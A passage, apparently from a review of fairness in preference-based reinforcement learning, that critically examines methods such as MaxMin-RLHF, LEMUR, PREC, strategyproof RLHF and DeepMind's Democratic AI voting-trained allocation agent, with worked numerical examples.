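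Drago and colleagues prove that, in this model, even unlimited answers reveal only the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the program may swap their labels. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. For example, giving one person 2 more and two others 1 less each has the same sum and spread as giving one person 1.73 more, another 1.73 less and the third nothing. A designer who applied max-min to the learned components could therefore protect a mixture of several people's interests instead of the worst-off person.

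The answers also don't determine how large the conflicts are. When γ is unknown, Drago and colleagues' method sets it at or above its true value, and an overestimate makes the learned gaps between objectives too small. This could affect fairness, although Drago and colleagues don't study welfare functions. If the learned gaps were 40% of their true size, A's returns of 10 and 2 would appear as 7.6 and 4.4, and B's as 5.7 and 5.3. The Gini function would then narrowly favour A.

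The only illustration of the theory uses a simulated judge, which made 5,000 comparisons of movements on a 5 × 5 grid. With two objectives, the program recovered both closely, up to a constant. With three, it wrongly assigned part of the penalty for going near obstacles to the other two objectives.

One way to remove the ambiguity is to tell judges how much each objective counts. According to Drago and colleagues, *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the judge weights with each pair of clips. In the factory, the question might be which shift is better if the faster worker's results count for 80% and the slower worker's for 20%. Drago and colleagues object that the judge would have to put numbers on the outcomes and combine them. This is much the same difficulty as choosing λ directly, which comparisons were supposed to avoid.

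### A separate reward for each judge

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, solve the labelling problem by training a separate reward model on each judge's answers. If the two factory workers were the judges, it would be clear which component belonged to which worker. The program then trains six policies that weigh the judges differently, and each judge can pick a favourite.

Separate answers don't show how one judge's rewards compare with another's, though. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the slower worker's score for every shift doesn't change the predictions about that worker's choices. But it changes the two workers' scores from 10 and 2 to 10 and 12 under A, and from 6 and 5 to 6 and 15 under B. The Gini function was higher for B before the change, but is now higher for A, at 16 to 13.5.

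The size of a worker's rewards also depends on how consistently that worker answers. If one worker picks one shift over another 73% of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of 1. If a second worker makes the same choice 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6, so the more consistent worker appears to have more at stake. Someone has to set a common zero and unit before a welfare function can identify who is worse off. In Siddique and colleagues' method, a judge who follows the Gini function and weighs both workers' outcomes together can provide a common scale, but not the labels.

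In their main experiments, Adikari and colleagues used two simulated judges on four tasks: landing a spacecraft, moving two kinds of robot forwards, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. On one of the movement tasks, one judge favoured speed and the other favoured saving energy. LEMUR came closer than any rival method to matching an agent trained on the judges' true rewards. Agents that pooled both judges' answers in one reward model, or that maximised the average of two learned rewards, made almost no progress. LEMUR normally used 3,900 comparisons per judge on that movement task, but 260 were enough for adequate policies.

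Adikari and colleagues also retested Siddique and colleagues' method, which earned reasonable rewards on the drawer task without reliably closing the drawer and made little progress on the other tasks. The method was at a disadvantage because on three of the four tasks it kept its original training algorithm, PPO, while LEMUR used one that learns repeatedly from stored experience. LEMUR also learned far more slowly when it used PPO.

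The scoring also favours methods that produce several policies. For each judge, Adikari and colleagues report the best result from any policy in the set, so the two judges' scores can come from different policies. LEMUR had six policies and Siddique and colleagues' method had one. A factory robot can follow only one policy at a time, so a fair test would measure how well a single policy serves both workers.

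One of Adikari and colleagues' measures, the Gini score, does this. On the task that sets speed against energy, the best single run scored 4,886 for LEMUR and 3,313 for *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. But a Gini score can rise because the total is higher, even if the split is no more equal. The judges' interests on this task also may not have differed much. In a side experiment, Adikari and colleagues blended two policies in five different proportions, and the judges ranked the five blends in the same order, from returns of 820 and 498 for the worst to 2,428 and 1,548 for the best. Adikari and colleagues present the Gini score only as a diagnostic and leave a proper study of fairness to future work.

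Adikari and colleagues also ran a small trial with two human judges, both from the research team. One had written instructions to prefer fast running, and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. Training on the first judge's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the second's alone produced a low crouch. Based on how it looked, the researchers describe a policy trained on both sets of answers as a balance between the two. The trial shows that people can supply enough comparisons for the method to work, but both judges knew the method and were following assigned goals, and nobody rated whether the compromise was fair.

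## Combining feedback from people who disagree

When workers disagree about how a robot should behave, the simplest approach is to pool their answers and fit a single reward model to them. Suppose 80% of the answers come from workers who choose a fast robot over a gentle one 90% of the time, and 20% come from workers who choose the gentle one 90% of the time. Across the pooled answers, workers choose the fast robot in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a reward gap of about 1.05. An agent that maximises this reward always moves fast, just as it would if the smaller group had never answered.

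The pooled model also can't show that there were two groups, because a workforce in which everybody picked speed 74% of the time would produce the same reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in language models and proves that the pooled reward must differ from a group's own reward by a minimum amount, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the answers shrinks.

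In one of their tests, the language model GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. The table shows how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred when one group outnumbered the other by 2:1. At 10:1, the model did worse than guessing for the minority, usually favouring the answer they had rejected.

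### Serving the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues' alternative infers groups from people's choices, so nobody has to say which group they belong to. The program starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to the people assigned to it and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In their test with 60 simulated users, every user was in the right group after four rounds. The program then applies max-min to the groups to train the policy. At each update, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

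For three pairs of groups, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. Judged by the minority's standards, pooled models trained at 10:1 won 45% to 46% of the comparisons, and MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60%. But MaxMin-RLHF's reward models appear to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so a pooled model trained at 1:1 is a fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was about 1 to 8 percentage points higher than that model's. The test used only 50 instructions and no human participants.

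Group size makes no difference under max-min. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also lets two people who are hard to please determine the policy for two hundred others.

### When one person's scale doubles

Max-min has to identify who is worst off, which requires comparing one person's reward with another's. Suppose three people share a robot and their reward models score two policies, x and y:

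| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| x, person 3's scale doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| y, person 3's scale doubled | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3 |

Max-min chooses y before person 3's scores are doubled and x afterwards, although nobody's preferences have changed. Person 3 prefers y throughout, so the doubling leads to the policy they like less. With the sum, doubling helps person 3 by erasing x's lead and producing a tie, and multiplying their scores by more than 2 would give y the higher total. Larger numbers give person 3 more influence over a sum, but under max-min they make person 3 look better off and so less in need of help.

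Learned rewards have this problem because their scale is partly arbitrary. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling a person's rewards, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which policy is best for that person. A program that infers rewards from someone's behaviour therefore can't distinguish between these versions. Rewards learned from comparisons also have an arbitrary zero point, and their unit depends on how consistently a person answers. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm compares the groups' learned rewards directly, so an arbitrary constant in one reward model could determine which group counts as worst served.

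A common fix is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst possible policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. If the worst policy gives all three people a reward of 0, person 3's scores become 0.56 for x and 1 for y, and max-min chooses y. But if some policy that nobody would ever use gives person 3 a reward of −1.1, their rescaled score for x rises to 0.8 and max-min chooses x. Rescaling also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, even if the robot's worst behaviour is annoying for one person and painful for another.

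Which option has the highest Nash welfare doesn't depend on the unit of each person's scores, but it can depend on their zero point. In the example, x wins at either scale. Subtracting 0.4 from both of person 3's original scores changes the products to 0.1 for x and 0.18 for y, so y wins.

Alamdari and colleagues avoid both problems by using ranks. They describe a policy by how often the robot takes each action in each situation, so every policy is a point in a geometric shape. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less. Doubling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change that share. Their max-quantile rule is to choose the policy whose lowest rank among all the people is as high as possible. They prove that, however many people there are, some policy always ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies for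 every person. In the factory, if each worker wants as many parts as possible, the rule gives each of them half.

They tested this in a simulation where an inspector could check only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five simulated people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random number between 0.25 and 5. The Gini index of the rescaled returns, where 0 means equality, was 0.44 when the policy maximised the sum, 0.29 under max-min with ties broken in favour of the next worst off, and 0.02 under the max-quantile rule. The Borda count, a voting rule that adds up everyone's ranks, also scored 0.02.

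Measuring inequality after rescaling favours the rank-based rules because it ignores differences in scale. If one person really stood to lose 20 times as much as another, a policy that ignored this would look equal on the index but might not be fair.

Ranks also depend on how engineers describe the robot's actions. Suppose the factory robot can hand parts to the faster worker with either of two arms, and the engineers list these as separate actions. More of the possible policies now favour the faster worker, so an even split beats only 25% of policies for that worker and 75% for the slower one. The max-quantile rule would give the faster worker about 71% of the parts, even though it makes no difference to either worker which arm the robot uses.

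### Policies that no group would block

A minority may care more about avoiding a policy it can't accept than about getting its favourite. The proportional veto core gives each group power to reject policies in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of the people can block a policy if all of them prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. Alamdari and colleagues adapt an algorithm that finds a policy no group can block. Each of n people in turn strikes out the 1/n of all policies they like least, and the program picks a policy from what remains. If two workers each want more parts, each strikes out half the possible splits, leaving only the even one.

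In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) argue that veto rules suit decisions in which protecting minorities is the main concern. Taking turns to veto can give people unequal power over the result, and the paper presents a way of selecting a winner that treats all voters alike. It also shows that a pessimistic voter can efficiently work out how to manipulate the core by misreporting. A further weakness of Alamdari and colleagues' version is that it picks the remaining policy with the highest total welfare, so the last step again depends on how the program scales each person's rewards.

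### One policy for each cluster of users

If each person uses their own robot, the robots don't all need the same policy. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise between one policy for everyone and one for each user. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a small number of clusters and trains a policy for each cluster.

Regulation is part of the argument for having few policies. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are prescription devices, and their makers must provide software validation, a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation. Kim and colleagues argue that checking a separately learned policy for every patient would be a substantial burden on a manufacturer, but checking three or five would be feasible. Most users also give too few labels to train a reliable reward model of their own.

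PREC works as follows:

1. **Shared encoder.** A neural network learns from everyone's recorded movements to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This gives it a compact description of every state and action in 128 numbers. It doesn't use people's labels, so their mistakes can't affect it.
2. **Assignment to clusters.** Each user marks short recordings as good or bad. Each cluster has a small network that turns the encoder's description into a reward, and the program assigns each user to the cluster whose reward best predicts that user's labels.
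3. **Updating the rewards.** The program refits each cluster's reward to its members' labels. It also includes everyone else's labels at a weight of 0.05, to stop a small cluster from overfitting. It repeats the assignment and the update eight times.
4. **One policy per cluster.** A standard algorithm trains each policy on the recorded movements, using that cluster's reward.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a user has given three labels. One cluster's reward gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and their product is 0.504. Another's gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, for a product of 0.12. If the two clusters start with equal odds, the user joins the first because its product is higher.

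The small weight on outsiders' labels matters most for minorities. If 30 users each give the same number of labels, a cluster of two has a total weight of 2 from its members and 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 from everyone else, so about 41% of the influence on its reward comes from outsiders. This makes the reward more stable but also pulls it towards what other users want.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 simulated users. Each user had a program that scored movement on three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait, and labeled a recording good if the weighted score was above 0.5. The users differed only in how they weighted the qualities. Each user gave 50 or 100 labels, depending on the robot, and in some tests the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error.

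The study measured welfare in three ways: the mean score across users, the mean for the worst-off 30%, and Nash welfare, here the geometric mean. Without label errors, PREC with three or five clusters scored highest on all three measures for every robot, ahead of pooled models and several methods that model each user separately. It mostly kept this advantage when labels contained errors. The table gives averages over versions with two, three and five clusters. The last column shows PREC without the special encoder or the weight on outsiders' labels.

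| Simulated robot | All users | Worst-off 30% | Worst-off 30%, simpler PREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.555 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.132 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.188 |

The two additions helped the worst-off users greatly on one robot and only slightly on the others. Even with both additions, the worst-off users of the Ant robot scored 0.165 out of 1. The Nash figures for Ant also contain an error. The simpler version's geometric mean is given as 0.421 and its ordinary mean as 0.413, but a geometric mean cannot be higher than the ordinary mean of the same scores.

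How PREC compares with other methods also depends on how many labels each user gives. On the Hopper robot, with 500 labels per user, separate policies for each user had the highest mean and Nash welfare. With few labels, a single pooled policy was best or nearly best for the worst-off users, but its result fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. When data are scarce, a policy that suits everybody moderately well may therefore serve people with unusual preferences better than one based on a poor guess about what they want.

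PREC gives each cluster its own policy, so it doesn't have to determine which cluster is worse off. The welfare measures compare users, which makes sense here because the simulated users all score movement on the same scale from 0 to 1. Real users have no shared scale. Unlike comparisons, good and bad labels provide a kind of zero point, but a strict user and a lenient one may have different thresholds for what counts as good.

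No one wore an exoskeleton in these tests, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. Someone has to choose the number of clusters. Each cluster still pools its members' labels, so a minority within a cluster can be outvoted. Clustering doesn't help when people share one robot, since the two factory workers can't each have the same parts divided the way they prefer.

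### Settling a disagreement by argument

People who share a robot can also give reasons for what they want. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that gives older people tests of balance and walking. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it. The robot decides by weighing their arguments and its own observations, without learning a reward.

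Each argument has a base score τ between 0 and 1, and can support or attack other arguments. If E is the total strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers, its final strength is

τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive, and τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise.

In one example, all base scores are 0.5. The caregiver has two arguments for repeating the test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The patient's lack of time counts against it. For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives it a strength of 0.6. Not repeating gets 0.4. The patient then loses balance, which adds a risk of falling, with a strength of 0.6, to the case against repeating. E falls to −0.1, so repeating drops to 0.495 and not repeating rises to 0.505. The robot therefore doesn't repeat the test.

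Civit and colleagues also ran every possible combination of arguments, with all base scores at 0.5:

| Who wants to repeat the test? | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Caregiver | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

The robot rarely repeats a test, whoever asks for it. Any one of four warning signs is enough to indicate a risk of falling, so that risk is present in 15 of every 16 combinations, though it might be much rarer in practice. These percentages describe the set of arguments and don't predict how often the robot would do what patients ask.

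This approach lets people see which argument decided the matter and challenge it. Health professionals and patients helped write the arguments, but the evaluation is a worked example, not a trial. Strength also depends on how many arguments a person has. Giving higher scores to a caregiver's medical arguments might improve decisions, but Civit and colleagues warn that it could put caregivers' wishes above patients' autonomy.

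People can also inflate their own scores. In another example, a busy caregiver assigns 0.9 to an argument against repeating the test, and a patient who wants an accurate result assigns 0.7 to the opposing argument. The robot doesn't repeat the test, but it would if the patient claimed a score of 1. Civit and colleagues suggest future work on detecting such manipulation.

### Why judges may exaggerate

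Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences to methods that learn from comparisons. Suppose robot a scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for gentleness, and robot b scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for gentleness. Judge 1 cares only about speed, and judge 2 gives both qualities a weight of ½:

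| Robot | Judge 1, honest | Judge 1, claiming to dislike gentleness | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If both judges are honest, the lowest score is 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b, so max-min chooses a. If judge 1 instead gives gentleness a weight of −1, the lowest score for a falls to 0 and max-min chooses b, which judge 1 prefers. Max-min therefore gives people a reason to make the options they dislike look terrible for them, while a sum gives them a reason to exaggerate how much they care. A judge who can only choose between clips can exaggerate by always answering consistently, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns consistent answers into larger rewards.

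Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one method that maximises total welfare, a single dishonest judge can reduce average welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing. The judge does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody but comes with the option the judge slightly prefers.

A method is strategyproof if no judge can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. With k judges, any strategyproof method can produce an average welfare k times lower than the best possible. The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting. With three or more possible winners, a deterministic strategyproof rule must always choose the same voter's favourite. Suppose four people share a robot and the method always gives person 1 their favourite policy. That policy might be worth 1 to person 1 and almost nothing to the others, while person 1's second choice is worth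 nearly 1 to all four. The method then achieves about a quarter of the possible total. Adding randomness to the method doesn't improve the worst case.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each judge values each feature and take the median for each feature. The program then picks the policy with the best guaranteed result, given the uncertainty in the estimates. If three judges give speed weights of 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2. It stays at 2 if the third judge claims 60, whereas the average would rise from 3 to 21. Using the median makes the method approximately strategyproof. Judges may still gain a little by misreporting because the program estimates their weights from a limited number of comparisons, but the possible gain shrinks as they make more comparisons.

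The guarantee assumes that the robot can adjust every feature independently, for example by being as fast as possible and as gentle as possible at once. If the estimates are exact, the program sets each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when the median is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Suppose 60% of judges give gentleness a weight of −1 and 40% give it +5. The average is +1.4, but the median is −1, so the robot would be as rough as possible.

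Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the loss of welfare disappears as the numbers of judges and comparisons grow. Their proof assumes that the median and the average get closer with more judges, which doesn't happen when opinions are as lopsided as these. The assumption that features are independent also excludes the factory, where giving a part to one worker means the other doesn't get it.

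## Training an allocation rule on votes

A designer can let people try two allocation rules, one of them an agent's, and reward the agent for every vote its rule wins. This avoids having to estimate what each person wants and then look for a compromise. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used this approach at the AI company DeepMind to train an agent that divides money among four people. They then had new players vote between the agent's rule and its rivals.

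### An investment game with unequal players

At the start of each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. These amounts stay the same throughout the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players. The referee can be a formula, a person or a trained agent.

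Koster and colleagues compared their agent with three formulas that represent familiar political positions:

- **Equal division** ("strict egalitarian") gives everyone the same amount.
- **Payment by contribution** ("libertarian") returns 1.6 coins for each coin a player put in.
- **Payment relative to means** ("liberal egalitarian") divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins that players put in, so 1 coin out of 2 counts as much as 5 out of 10.

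The table shows how many coins each player would have after one round if the richer player started with 10 and each poorer player with 2.

| Formula | Everyone contributes everything | Only the richer player contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 6.4 / 6.4 | 12.4 / 2.4 |
| Payment by contribution | 16 / 3.2 | 10 / 3.2 |
| Payment relative to means | 6.4 / 6.4 | 10 / 3.2 |

Payment by contribution gives everyone a reason to invest but preserves the initial inequality. Equal division and payment relative to means can produce equality, but only if the richer player gives up coins. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under equal division and rose under payment by contribution. When the starting amounts were unequal, the poorer players quickly began to contribute under payment relative to means, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat. A rule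 can therefore lose votes because it divides the fund unequally or because players contribute little under it.

### How a vote becomes a reward

Training the agent with live voters would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players from roughly 4,000 records of people in pilot games. Each simulated player was a neural network that predicted a person's next contribution from what everyone had contributed and received so far. The simulated players played one game under the agent and another under payment relative to means, which had won a simulated tournament among fixed formulas. They then voted. The probability of a vote for the agent was

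P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(r_agent − r_rival)))

where r is the player's payout from the fund divided by their starting coins, added up over the ten rounds. Pilot data had shown that this relative payout was the best predictor of people's votes. The agent's reward was the total number of votes it could expect.

If the agent pays a player an extra tenth of their starting coins in every round, r rises by 1 and the chance of that player's vote rises from 50% to 80%. That tenth is one coin for the player who starts with 10, but a fifth of a coin for a player who starts with 2. If the agent moved one coin a round from the richer player to the three poorer ones, and nobody changed their contributions, its expected votes would rise from 2 out of 4 to about 2.9. The voting formula therefore favours redistribution before the agent has learned anything, and the main restraint is that the richer player may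 stop contributing.

The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. In the table's last row, a richer player who contributes everything receives 6.4 coins from the fund, while one who contributes nothing receives none but ends the round with 10. The formula treats the first result as better for the player, even though it leaves them with 3.6 fewer coins. People may judge a referee by what it hands out, but a player with a high r didn't necessarily do well overall.

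### Elections among new players

For the main elections, Koster and colleagues recruited 2,508 new participants. Each group played ten practice rounds with equal division and then ten rounds under each of two rules, one of them the agent's. Nobody explained the rules, so participants had to learn them from experience. They then voted on which rule to use in four more rounds for real money. The chance of playing under a rule equalled its share of the group's four votes, so no one could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

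The table shows the agent's share of the votes against each formula. The breakdown comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

| Coins of each poorer player | Equal division | Payment by contribution | Payment relative to means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.1% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
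| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 (all equal) | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% |
| All games | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% |

(The counts behind the last column add up to 1,768 votes, but the reported total is 1,744. With the larger number, the overall share would be 53.8%.)

The agent clearly beat equal division and payment by contribution. Its lead over payment relative to means was small and came mostly from games in which everyone started with the same amount. In the two most unequal settings combined, it won 47.4% of the vote, which Koster and colleagues describe as no reliable difference. They tested only whether the agent did better, so their test couldn't have detected that it did worse. The 43.5% in the top row looks more like a loss than a tie, although the four votes in a group aren't independent. The simulated players' votes had given 51% or 52% in every row of that column, so they were a poor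 guide to how the margin would vary with inequality.

### The rule the agent learned

The agent saw only the current round, so its rule is fairly easy to describe. It broadly paid players relative to their means, which redistributed coins from the richer player. It also penalized free riding harshly, returning almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

Koster and colleagues report that this rule struck a better balance between total earnings and equality than the rival rules did. The penalty gave the richer player a stronger reason to invest than simply paying players according to how much they invested relative to their means.

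Whether this penalty is fair depends on why someone contributes little. The players in the game didn't need their coins to live on, so anyone who kept them chose to. Outside the game, a poor household might be unable to spare half its income, and the same rule would punish it for being poor.

### What the human data added

Two further experiments help show what the agent gained from human data. In one, Koster and colleagues trained a second agent with simulated players who tried only to maximise their own earnings. Of 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the original agent's rule. When starting amounts were unequal, the second agent paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players the rule was meant to please. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular, so data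 on human play seem to have mattered only when players started with unequal amounts.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the votes. According to the earlier version, the self-interested simulated players differed from the others only in how they contributed. They all voted by the same formula, which came from human votes. To isolate the effect of the votes, the researchers could have trained another agent with the same human-like players but a different reward, such as a welfare function chosen by an engineer. The closest thing to such an agent in the elections was payment relative to means, a fairness rule from political philosophy, which did about as well as the trained agent when inequality was greatest.

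The other experiment tested whether people could design a better rule themselves. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games with starting amounts of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, 62.4% of players preferred the agent to the human referee, or 63.3% in the earlier version. The players didn't know which referee was human, and the researchers delayed the agent's decisions so its speed wouldn't give it an advantage. Human referees were less willing than the agent to give the richer player a low payout, and they rewarded the poorer players too little for contributing a large part of what they had.

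The human referees' goal was to win votes, so the result doesn't show that the agent had a better sense of fairness. The agent also trained on about five million simulated games, while each referee practised on three and a half games. But the referees had a lifetime of experience with sharing and, unlike the agent, could take a player's past behaviour into account.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that uses neural networks to design economic rules, gives another example of what can happen without human data. A system called the AI Economist set taxes for simulated workers, and its reward was total income multiplied by a measure of equality. It chose rates that few voters would accept, above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for lower earners. But human data aren't always necessary. The review also describes a rule for the investment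 game that was trained only with simulated learners and still encouraged contributions from real people.

Researchers can also reduce their own influence on the result. Koster and colleagues chose the rival their agent had to beat during training, and an agent trained against a different rival might have learned a different rule. *HCMD-zero* (2022) avoids this choice by starting with two copies of a random rule. People play under both copies and vote, simulated players learn from the results, and the agent trains to win more votes than its previous version. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rivals designed by people.

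### What the votes measured

Each simulated player voted according to its own payout, so it would vote for a rule that paid it well even if another player got nothing. The reward therefore contained no judgment of whether a division was fair.

Real voters had broader concerns, but mostly considered their own interests. After voting, participants said which referee would be fairer, which would be better for everyone and which would be better for them individually. All three answers predicted their votes, but the answer about their own results was by far the strongest predictor. Koster and colleagues also tried models based on inequality or other players' payouts, but these fitted the votes less well. The elections are therefore good evidence that most players were more satisfied under the agent's rule than under most of its rivals. They are weaker evidence that players considered it fair,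 especially since being favoured can raise fairness ratings, as it did in the second Tetris experiment.

One way to make votes more like judgments of fairness is to hold them before people know their own position. The idea comes from Rawls, and *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. In a game about harvesting trees, participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximise the group's harvest. Some knew how productive their own position would be, and others didn't.

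In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their position had between 2.2 and 9.3 times the odds of choosing help for the worst off, compared with people who knew it. They also referred to fairness more often in three of those studies. In the second study, Weidinger and colleagues moved some participants who had chosen to help the worst off into a position where this no longer benefited them. Of those who had chosen without knowing their position, 66% kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

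The wording of the options may also have influenced the result. The fifth study labelled them only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and not knowing one's position had no significant effect. Still, the method would be easy to try in the investment game. Players could experience both rules from several positions, then vote before learning how many coins they would have in the final rounds.

### Minorities and decisions outside the game

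The agent's reward was the total number of votes, so a minority had influence only through its few votes and its effect on everyone else's payouts. The richer player was outnumbered three to one but could hold 10 of the group's 16 coins. A rule that neglected this player emptied the fund and lost the other players' votes too. Wealth gave this player protection that a poor minority wouldn't have. If three players had 10 coins and the fourth had 2, the fourth's refusal to contribute would reduce the fund by at most 6%. An agent that paid this player nothing would risk only one vote in four.

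Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they usually do in real economies. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the agent's objective, but didn't test any. Max-min and the veto rules discussed earlier are candidates.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling the method democratic. They argue that democracy also requires political leadership, organised groups and deliberation, during which people may change their minds. Players in the experiment could not discuss the rules or propose their own. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the method's developers, accept that votes alone provide only a limited version of democracy. Koster and colleagues present the agent as a research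 tool and say that elected representatives should decide which policies to adopt.

Using such a rule outside the laboratory also poses practical problems. The participants were online workers from the United Kingdom and the United States who earned up to £8 in half an hour. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that simulated people can predict behaviour poorly in situations the training data don't cover, such as when a whole group shifts from one habit to another. People who know their behaviour will train the system might also play strategically to influence it. The elections guarded against strategic voting in the final choice, but not against such manipulation during training.

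### Rewarding total returns instead of votes

A later experiment left votes out of the reward and still reduced inequality. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), an agent controlled a shared pool of 200 units. Each round, the agent offered units to four players, who chose how many to keep and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200 and couldn't recover if it ran out. The pool lasted indefinitely if the players kept no more than about 29% of what they received.

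The reward was the total number of units the players kept over 40 rounds. It had no fairness term, and nobody's opinion affected it. The researchers used data from 537 earlier games only to build simulated players that behaved like people. Human behaviour therefore influenced which policy earned the most reward, but the researchers decided what the reward measured.

In the first experiment, 40 groups played under the agent and 40 under each of three fixed rules. One rule offered each player an equal share of the pool, another made offers in proportion to what players had just returned, and the third mixed the two. Under proportional offers, players who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and could never rejoin. No game under this rule ended with all four players still taking part, and the Gini coefficient was just under 0.4. Equal offers produced a coefficient of about 0.1,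 but mainly because the pool collapsed and everyone ended up with little.

The agent produced a total about 150% higher than proportional offers, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2. When the pool was low, it favoured players who returned more and stopped making offers to free riders, usually for one to five rounds, before drawing them back with a generous offer. It treated everyone more equally as the pool filled. All four players were still active at the end of about 36% of its games, only slightly more than the 30% under the mixed rule.

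The factory robot that maximised output gave the slower worker nothing, whereas this agent included more people, but only because that helped sustain the pool. When the researchers trained a new version on more data, it produced a higher total than a simpler rule but divided that total less equally.

The simpler rule was the researchers' own imitation of the first agent. It gives the equal part of the offers a weight of

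w = (units in the pool / 200)²²

and makes the rest proportional to what players returned. With a full pool, all offers are equal. At 190 units the equal part has a weight of about a third, and at 180 about a tenth. In the second experiment, this rule produced about as high a total as the first agent and a lower Gini coefficient.

Players also rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the new agent, and they were more willing to play under it again. They may have preferred its more equal results, but they also knew more about how it worked. The researchers explained how the simple rule would respond to a full or empty pool, but told the agent's players only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Giving both groups equally detailed explanations, or none, would show how much of the difference in perceived fairness came from the rules themselves.

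## Turning stated priorities into reward code

A health worker who thinks low-income mothers need more help can say so in one sentence, without holding a vote or comparing dozens of clips. A language model can turn that sentence into a reward function. Researchers developed this approach mainly for a telephone service for mothers in India. They mostly tested whether the program followed the instruction, which it can do without being fair.

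### Too many mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers in low-income communities. Many of them stop listening. A live call from a health worker can get a mother listening again, but there are far more mothers than the workers can call. Everyone still receives the messages and can request a call, so the program only decides who gets the extra calls.

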